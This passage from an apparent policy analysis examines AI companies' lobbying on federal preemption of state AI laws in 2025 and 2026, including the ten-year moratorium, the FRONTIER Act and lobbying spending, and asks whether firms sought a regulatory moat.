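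Google asked for preemption more directly. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) urged the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Google wanted a "unified national framework" focused on national security, but named no duty that it should place on developers. It also argued that regulation should address particular applications and rely on existing sector rules. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quoted another passage, in which Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Google had made a similar argument to the European Commission in 2022.

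Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, also argued in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) that "the federal government–not individual states–must lead" in regulating a national AI market. States would still police harmful conduct within their borders. The firm opposed rules on model development at any level of government, so the federal regulation it favored would have placed few new obligations on developers.

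Meta spent most of its submission defending open-weight models against possible export controls. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta also warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation. That warning is not a request for Congress to override state laws. PYMNTS lists no request for preemption among Microsoft's priorities, which included electricity, access to government data and laws against deepfake fraud.

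Anthropic (2025) sent its comments on 6 March, a week before OpenAI and Google. A summary posted online, *Anthropic’s submission to the White House’s RFI on AI policy*, lists its main subjects as government testing of models, export controls, security standards for AI laboratories, energy, the use of AI in government, and better tracking of economic effects. Preemption is not among them. Anthropic also did not ask for a licensing system or any similar barrier. Most of its requests were for action by the government itself.

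Two of the plainest requests for federal law to override state AI laws came from Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase, which do not sell frontier models. Neither would gain from higher costs for a start-up that trains language models. They wanted fewer laws to comply with, and the same motive is enough to explain the requests from OpenAI and Google.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans soon proposed something broader than OpenAI or Google had requested. They added a ten-year moratorium to H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that Trump called the "Big Beautiful Bill". It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The exceptions were mainly for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The moratorium came with no federal safety duties for AI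 developers. The House passed the package, with the moratorium in section 43201(c)(1), on 22 May 2025 (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

The Senate was considering the package under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass budget measures but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who led the effort, therefore had to recast the ban as a condition on federal money. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban, his team's vague wording gave the provision a wider reach than the team publicly claimed.

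In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. Common Dreams, a progressive news site that relayed the report, adds that the four companies spent nearly $19 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2025. That sum covers every issue they lobbied on, from taxes to antitrust, and the amount spent on the moratorium can't be determined from it. If the Financial Times report is right, lobbyists for Microsoft were seeking the moratorium only a few months after the company had sent the White House a list of priorities that did not include preemption.

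Common Dreams also names Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril among the executives who publicly championed the ban. In 2023, Altman was calling for global AI regulation.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in a New York Times op-ed in June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO: GOP AI regulation proposal ‘too blunt’* quotes the main passages. Amodei called the motives for the ban "understandable", since inconsistent state laws could be burdensome or weaken the United States against China. But he thought AI was changing too fast for a ban that long. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

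On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters had nothing to gain by voting for the provision once it was certain to lose. The Center for American Progress, which had no reason to overstate support for the moratorium, attributes the defeat to bad drafting and the constraints of reconciliation, and warns that many senators still favoured blocking state laws. The vote does show that four of the richest companies in the world could not get the moratorium through a friendly Congress.

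### After the Senate vote

In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest ‘Tens of Millions’ to Combat State-Level AI Bills* reported that Meta was setting up a super PAC and that industry lobbyists hoped to attach a ban on state AI laws to a later bill. The most promising candidate was the defence bill that Congress has to pass every year. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to it in late 2025 and then gave up.

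The campaign faced resistance from some Republicans. Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina, wrote a letter against curbing state AI laws, and nearly 300 state lawmakers signed it. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* also quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying of his planned consumer protections, "We have a right to do this."

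The White House was more receptive. Its Action Plan, published on 23 July, suggested that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they distribute federal money. The advocacy group Demand Progress called this a "zombie" moratorium in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025). *The AI Action Plan*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, judged that the plan's measures would be unenforceable unless Congress acted.

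On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving federal broadband programme money left over after networks have been built. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the order also instructed White House officials to draft legislation that would set a uniform federal policy and preempt conflicting state laws.

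A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. It could invoke the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine courts have drawn from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Under this doctrine, a state law may be invalid if it burdens trade between states too heavily for the local benefit it brings. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Evidence Gap* argues that judges lack good evidence about both the burden and the benefit. States continued to legislate after the order. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer.

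Carpenter and Moss list preemption among the tools of corrosive capture, and the campaign's aim fits that category because the companies were trying to weaken or prevent rules. Congress passed no preemption law, so no capture occurred there. The executive order did change policy in the industry's favour, but Trump had promised lighter regulation before taking office, and officials such as his AI adviser David Sacks also wanted it. No published evidence shows that the companies' requests caused the order.

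### The patchwork argument

Opponents of state laws warn of a "patchwork", in which a company has to follow different rules in every state. This argument is serious because it implies that state laws themselves protect large companies from smaller rivals. Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz made the case for start-ups in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). If adapting a product to one state's law cost $50,000 in legal and engineering work, complying with ten incompatible state laws would cost $500,000. That would be 10 percent of revenue for a start-up with sales of $5 million, but 0.0025 percent for a company with sales of $20 billion. Under these assumptions, preemption would help small firms most, and someone who cared only about competition could reasonably support it.

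Whether the costs add up in this way depends on how the laws fit together. If c₁ to cₙ are the costs of complying with each of n state laws, incompatible laws cost a company

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

whereas if the strictest law satisfies all the others, the company pays roughly

C = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

In testimony at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute argued that one or two large states would impose their standard on the whole country, because companies would have to meet the most aggressive standard. This is a fair objection to letting California or New York decide for everyone, but it concerns who makes the rule and is hard to reconcile with the complaint that there are too many rules.

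The number of state AI bills is a poor guide to the burden on AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz counted more than 1,000 in 2025, while the trade association CCIA counted 1,134, of which 131 became law. The law firm Mintz (2025) counted only 260 introduced and 22 enacted in the first half of the year, presumably because it used a narrower definition. By both CCIA's and Mintz's counts, fewer than one in eight passed. Many of the bills dealt with sexual deepfakes or election misinformation, not how companies train models.

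Some state laws do apply to small developers. Colorado's law on high-risk systems, for instance, requires developers of those systems, including firms far from the frontier, to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The patchwork argument is strongest for laws of this kind. But OpenAI and Google had asked the White House to preempt state laws on frontier models, which exempt almost every start-up. Overriding the California, New York and Illinois laws would relieve the largest developers of compliance costs that their small rivals do not bear. This would slightly improve the leaders' position against start-ups, though without imposing new costs on anyone else.

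The moratorium was wider and would also have freed small firms from laws like Colorado's. It could therefore have favoured competition, while leaving people in every state without protections that Congress had no plan to replace.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, while the industry was looking for another bill to carry preemption, CCIA published an estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, would be extra tax revenue.

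The calculation depends on a chain of assumptions. Without state laws, businesses adopt AI faster; faster adoption raises productivity; higher productivity raises output; and the government taxes the additional output. Federal taxes amount to roughly 17 percent of the American economy, so $561 billion in revenue implies about

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

of extra output, close to 1 percent of everything the country will produce over the decade. That is a large effect to attribute to removing state laws, most of which are narrow. The assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own, and no independent body has produced the same figure. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as Wagener assumes, and the later steps shrank in proportion, the total would fall to about $320 billion.

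Even a correct estimate would not settle the question of competition, because the extra tax revenue could come from the income of large or small companies. Nor do federal savings measure the harm that a state law might prevent. The figure is useful mainly as evidence of what CCIA wanted. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, commissioned its economist to argue that AI should spread faster with fewer rules. That would be an odd argument for its members to fund if they were counting on rules to hold back their competitors.

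### The motives behind the campaign

The campaign is strong evidence against the moat hypothesis for OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the three asked for a strict federal law in 2025. They could have meant to clear away state law first and seek a strict federal law later, but a ten-year ban with nothing in its place would have been a slow and uncertain way to get one. They asked for limits on state law with few or no federal duties, as cost avoidance predicts. The ceiling explanation fits less well because no mild law was on offer, though OpenAI's voluntary partnership came closest. Google's framework, which lacked details, is what the reputation explanation would predict.

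The companies also appealed to the national interest, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China. OpenAI argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is equally true of federal laws, so it is an argument against regulating AI at all. Abiri contends that talk of an arms race generally works as an argument for deregulation and serves companies that want to avoid oversight. Platformer noted that OpenAI and Meta were citing DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled the industry that January, to support policies they had wanted before it was widely known. Executives may still sincerely fear losing to China, but that fear would lead them to seek lighter rules, which is again the opposite of what the regulatory-moat hypothesis predicts.

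### Anthropic's dissent

None of this reasoning applies to Anthropic, which wanted to keep the rules that the other companies wanted to remove. Whether the moat hypothesis fits Anthropic depends on its own record.

The moratorium would have saved Anthropic the same compliance costs as its competitors, so a wish to avoid costs does not explain why Amodei opposed it. But he proposed only a modest alternative, a national transparency standard requiring developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models and to disclose what they were doing to reduce the risks. Anthropic already did this voluntarily. Amodei wanted states to keep their power to legislate until Congress acted, but he also wanted their laws to be similarly narrow and "not overly prescriptive or burdensome", and he accepted that the national standard could then supersede them.

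The ceiling explanation predicts that a company will favour a light federal law that overrides stricter state ones. The timing gives this explanation some support, because in the same month Anthropic's Jack Clark was criticising New York's RAISE Act, then still in its stricter form. But the moratorium would have blocked the RAISE Act without any effort from Anthropic. If the company had mainly wanted to escape strict state laws, its best course would have been to say nothing and let Google and Meta do the lobbying.

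A moat against other large developers is harder to rule out, but as with SB 53, the advantage would be small because OpenAI and Google had also published testing policies. Amodei's proposal also did not require a licence or limit who could train a model.

The remaining explanations are concern about safety and concern for reputation, and the op-ed alone is not enough to distinguish them. Opposing the ban probably pleased customers and employees who worry about AI. It also put Anthropic at odds with the party that controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, though Amodei took care to praise Trump's policies on chip exports and infrastructure in the same article. Anthropic kept this position after the pressure had passed. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, written after the Senate vote, welcomed much of the plan but repeated the company's call for transparency standards.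 By March 2026, Amodei's condition was no longer unusual. *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to preemption, described a consensus that Congress should not override state AI laws without an accompanying national framework.

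## The federal bills of 2026

Once supporters of preemption mostly accepted that it had to come with federal rules, the debate moved to what those rules should require and whether states could go beyond them. This makes it easier to distinguish the moat hypothesis, in which a company needs strict federal duties that apply to its rivals, from the ceiling explanation, in which it can accept some federal duties as long as states can't add to them.

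| Proposal | Developers with the heaviest duties | Strongest requirement or power | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Continuing assessment by licensed private organisations | Three-year ban on laws "specifically regulating" model development |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Emergency orders suspending a model | Ban on new state duties in three areas, with no end date |
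| Senate draft, September | Makers of the most advanced models | Duty of care, and power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act, changes of 19 November | Full text not yet out | Full text not yet out | Stricter state laws survive |

### The White House framework and OpenAI's blueprint

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. Matt Schruers, president of the trade association CCIA, welcomed it the same day but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". Under the regulatory-moat hypothesis, a strict standard would favour CCIA's largest members, yet CCIA was already cautioning against one. It was also still opposing state laws. In May it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill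 that it said risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it.

OpenAI offered Congress much more in the blueprint for a federal law that it published on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, reprints it with notes on each provision. OpenAI had suggested a voluntary partnership in 2025, but it now proposed a law under which developers of frontier models would evaluate them for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, secure unreleased models against theft and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI said the law should contain no "blanket safe harbors" from liability, although it had asked for liability protections the year before.

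The blueprint also went beyond any state law by requiring a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the models once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests extending a missed deadline for a limited time instead.

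OpenAI called its plan for the states "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt rules that states had developed first, and federal law would then override state laws aimed at "the same frontier safety risks". The blueprint named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the foundation for the federal law. States would remain free to act in other areas, such as protecting young people and managing electricity.

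Khan concluded that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, definitions and auditing institutions that the duties depend on. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, for instance, or "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although the evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability all rely on the term. If Congress overrode state law before building the federal system, California's working law would cease to apply years before its replacement could function.

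This criticism is largely right, but the preemption proposal is not very precise either. OpenAI gave it little more than a sentence, and Khan warns that courts would have to decide what "the same frontier safety risks" means if Congress did not. Preemption is firmer mainly because Congress can enact it in one vote, while a system of qualified auditors takes years to build. OpenAI wrote that state laws should give way with the federal framework "in place", but did not explain whether that meant enacted or working. If it meant enacted, there could be several years without effective rules.

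The details of the blueprint could create a moat. OpenAI wrote that the law should not create unnecessary barriers for start-ups or lock in "today's industry structure". Khan replied that audits and evaluations would still act as a tollbooth for a start-up entering the frontier tier, and that OpenAI had not said where the threshold would lie or who would pay. CAISI would also develop its tests with the leading developers and use their measurements. Those companies could steer the tests toward methods they already practised, which would give them a real advantage over a newcomer. OpenAI's proposal leaves that possibility open, but the text does not show that OpenAI intends it. The incident-reporting duty, however, would place little burden on open-weight developers, because they cannot observe what happens to a model after people have downloaded it.

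### The Great American AI Act

Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in the House. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign on to a bill with preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support one.

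The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required them to hire "independent verification organizations", private bodies licensed by CAISI to judge whether a developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The draft would have raised CAISI's authorised budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

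Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought these duties were the best federal framework yet proposed and considerably stronger than state law. Illinois requires yearly audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to set standards for them, and developers choose and pay their own auditors, who may then compete to be the least troublesome. Under the federal framework, officials could set minimum standards for audits, revoke an auditor's licence and demand better safety frameworks. Bullock says that xAI meets California's disclosure rule with a cursory document, while its competitors publish fuller ones. A federal quality standard would therefore have burdened xAI more than OpenAI or Anthropic, an advantage that one large developer might seek over another.

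Trahan's office said the draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. Open-source projects and start-ups would then have had fewer obligations, because none of the draft's new ones applied to them. The largest companies would also have been freed from the California requirement, and Google, Microsoft and Meta had fought a similar disclosure rule in Brussels.

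The problem was how many other state laws the draft would preempt. It banned, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office distinguished between laws the draft would "federalize", such as California's SB 53, and laws it would preempt, but Roll Call noted that the bill contained no such distinction. No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock looked at how courts had read similar clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule for chatbots might be preempted if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock expected the draft to override a Texas law against developing AI to produce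 child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state laws on children's chatbots. He thought the draft would do more harm than good as written.

The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it turned the existing floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House, which had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, disliked that half of the bargain, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported.

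### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on 23 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It has three levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer must also retain a licensed verification organisation.

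The last two levels depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, while a very large one has more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would therefore count as large, although the June draft would have exempted it from the main duties. This change would suit a company seeking a moat, because it reaches well-funded challengers before they have many customers. It also has an obvious safety rationale, since low sales don't make a developer's model less dangerous. In *What They're Saying*, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office credits seven weeks of feedback for the revisions but does not say who asked for this one.

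Other parts of the bill suggest that it was not designed to keep rivals out. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a company could not later persuade them to bring in smaller rivals. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill covered a "handful of companies" and left start-ups alone (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

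One definition could undercut that promise. It counts the computing used in a model's original training as well as in any later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a start-up that fine-tuned a downloaded model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might become a frontier developer, even if it added very little computing of its own. It would owe only the lightest duties, but SB 1047 and the European guidelines both spared small fine-tuners more clearly. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence, and whether a leading developer supported that change would be evidence about the regulatory-moat hypothesis.

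The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Developers would need no permission before release, so this power is not a form of licensing. They would also gain some protection, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. In June the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. A developer might accept considerable regulation to avoid a surprise like that, regardless of how the rules affected its competitors.

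### What Section 9(b) would do

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, the preemption clause, forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or evaluations of how developers handle those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents to governments. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and pass general laws that do not target AI developers. The clause covers far less than the June draft. Bullock, who had opposed that draft as written, called the new bill the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere.

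The ban is nonetheless wider than the duties that replace it. It protects every company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, no state could require its developer to disclose the risk, and federal law would not require it either. A company that wanted to burden small rivals with paperwork would have little reason to want a clause that protects them from state requirements.

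The word "new" could mean obligations that federal law does not contain, or obligations that a state adds after Congress acts. On the second reading, California's existing law would survive. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) points to the first, because it describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as the California, New York and Illinois laws. Courts would look mainly at the bill's text, and a company facing a state lawsuit would have a strong incentive to argue for the broader ban.

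Timing is another weakness. Section 9 has no separate starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Unlike the three-year ban in June, it also has no expiry date. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Khan had identified the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint.

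The new bill dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report a breach of the new rules. But protection from retaliation is not among the three areas where Section 9 would override state law, so California's whistleblower rules would probably remain in force.

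### The Senate draft and the White House accord

In September, Senate negotiators were considering tougher terms, according to a Reuters report that cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the report. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

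The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 moratorium effort in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models of the relevant kind. A duty of care would expose those companies, but not smaller developers, to lawsuits. The power to block releases is closer to licensing and could slow a challenger that reached the frontier later. No text has been published, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

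While Congress negotiated, the administration obtained voluntary promises from companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

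A voluntary accord cannot raise the costs of a company that stays out of it, but it could affect competition indirectly. If Congress later makes audits compulsory, the six companies will already be paying auditors, so their extra cost of compliance (C in the condition for a moat) would be smaller than that of another large developer that had waited. The accord could equally serve companies that hope to persuade Congress that no law is necessary, or that simply want to look responsible.

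### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of "her updated" FRONTIER Act, as the announcement carried by Targeted News Service called it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the update turns Section 9(b) into floor preemption, so more protective state laws would survive. Democrats had just won the House, so Trahan had less need to win Republican votes by offering a ceiling, which would block those laws. Obernolte had wanted preemption for years, and a floor takes away most of what he negotiated for.

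An example shows how much depends on this change. Suppose federal law requires one audit a year and a state requires one every four months, roughly the interval for outside evaluations in the Massachusetts bill. Suppose also that each audit costs $2 million. If f is the yearly cost of the federal rule and s that of the state rule, a developer covered by both pays

ceiling: C = f = $2 million,

floor: C = max(f, s) = $6 million,

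provided that one of the state audits also satisfies the federal rule. If it does not, the developer pays $8 million under a floor. The ceiling therefore saves it $4 million to $6 million a year. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, even the larger saving is only 0.03 percent, so money is unlikely to be its main reason for caring. More frequent audits may delay releases or produce embarrassing findings, and a ceiling prevents those too.

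If the state exempts small developers, as California, New York and Illinois largely do, a start-up with $10 million in revenue that has never trained a frontier model would pay nothing under either kind of preemption. If the state audits everyone, the start-up would still pay nothing under the original Section 9(b), which shields all AI developers, but it would pay $6 million, or 60 percent of its revenue, under a floor that lets the state rule survive. A leading company that wanted to burden start-ups should therefore welcome a floor and then lobby states to cover small firms, while one that feared stricter state rules for itself should resist the floor.

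The revised bill may still be hard to apply. Someone will have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" when it requires more frequent audits but sets a lower standard for the auditors. The answer depends on wording that Trahan's office had not released by 29 November.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no later action. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

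### How the companies' positions fit

OpenAI's blueprint is the best evidence for the ceiling explanation, though it does not fit perfectly. OpenAI asked for a "single national framework", which would stop states from setting stricter rules on the risks the law covers, and it opposed the stricter evaluations in Massachusetts. But it also proposed a compulsory federal evaluation that no state required, and in August it asked California to toughen SB 53. A company that only wanted mild rules would not have done either. One possible reason is that, under reverse federalism, state laws become the model for federal law, so a company that helps write California's rules also helps shape the national ones. OpenAI may also have been concerned about its own models after the Hugging Face break-in.

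The moat hypothesis fits the evidence less well, because OpenAI wanted the evaluations "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems" and did not ask Congress to cover small developers. OpenAI's proposed role in designing the government's tests could still help it against other large companies.

On 28 July, Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organisations, including research institutes, safety groups and the Foundation for American Innovation. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz or CCIA. Their absence does not prove that they opposed the bill, since a congressional office chooses whom to quote and a company may prefer to help quietly. But the sponsors might have been expected to advertise industry support, especially if the bill favoured the leading developers, so the absence makes it harder to argue that the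 leading companies openly demanded the bill.

The FRONTIER Act would attach real duties to the national rules Google and Andreessen Horowitz requested in 2025, and a floor would leave much of the fragmentation Meta complained about. If the three companies support the bill on those terms, the cost-avoidance and ceiling explanations will both look weaker. In late November, Broadband Breakfast treated CCIA's answer as an open question. CCIA's complaints about a patchwork suggest it would dislike a floor, but trade associations sometimes accept a bill they dislike to avoid a worse one.

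In 2025 Amodei accepted that state laws could give way once Congress passed a national transparency standard, so Anthropic was not demanding a federal minimum that states could exceed. In 2026 Anthropic asked for much stricter federal rules, including government power to block unsafe models, and backed the Massachusetts bill. Section 9(b) as introduced would have overridden the Massachusetts bill's provisions for outside evaluations of catastrophic risk. A company seeking protection from demanding state laws would not have backed one that Congress was proposing to forbid.

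Supporting a strict state bill before Congress acts is consistent with the condition Amodei set in 2025. But Anthropic's view of how strict state rules should be did change, since Amodei had earlier wanted them to be narrow and light. This change counts against the ceiling explanation for Anthropic. Support for a floor would not by itself show whether Anthropic was motivated by safety or by a wish to burden other large developers, because both motives are compatible with stricter state rules. Telling them apart would require seeing whether Anthropic still supported a strict rule when its competitors were better prepared for it.

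## Election spending and registered lobbying

A company's spending on lobbying and elections is better evidence of what it wants than its statements are. Endorsing a bill costs almost nothing, but money spent on lobbyists or election advertisements can't go to computing power or salaries. A company that praised regulation only to look responsible would have little reason to help elect the politicians most likely to regulate it.

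Companies that lobby the U.S. federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which issues and bills they discussed, but they don't have to report which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. Federal totals also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have made most of the binding American rules on frontier AI.

Election filings are more informative, because a super PAC must name its donors and report what it spends for or against each candidate. But a donor can instead give to a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors publicly. If the nonprofit then gives the money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names only the nonprofit.

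### Registered lobbying

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia spent $4.9 million, and Andreessen Horowitz raised its lobbying budget. Raw Story reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.62 million that year, 12 percent more than in 2024, while Microsoft spent $10.1 million, 2 percent less.

OpenAI and Anthropic started much lower. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, and was spending more than $1 million a quarter by late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending over the same period, according to Financial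 Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, compiled the companies' filings for 2026. The second-quarter figures below come from its *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), and the first-quarter figures come from its earlier count, which Tech Oversight reproduced.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | First half of 2026 |
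|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million | About $13 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million | About $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | About $3.6 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | About $2.6 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |

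Meta spent another $5.9 million between July and September, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, put the combined third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Issue One counted $4.4 million for the same companies in that quarter, so POGO evidently uses a broader count.

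Meta's filing for the last quarter of 2025 listed bills on children's online safety, AI regulation and chip exports, among others, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. A company could have almost any motive for lobbying on topics like these. One that lists antitrust, for example, might want regulators to act against a competitor or to leave its own deals alone.

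The large companies' totals cover many subjects besides AI, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell AI, are easier to compare. Anthropic spent about 60 percent more than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, so an advocate's complaint to POGO that "all of the money" opposes regulation is overstated. But Anthropic also had a reason to hire lobbyists that was separate from safety legislation. Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, reported in *What the first AI elections tell us* that the Department of Defense had designated the company a supply chain risk early in the year.

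### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

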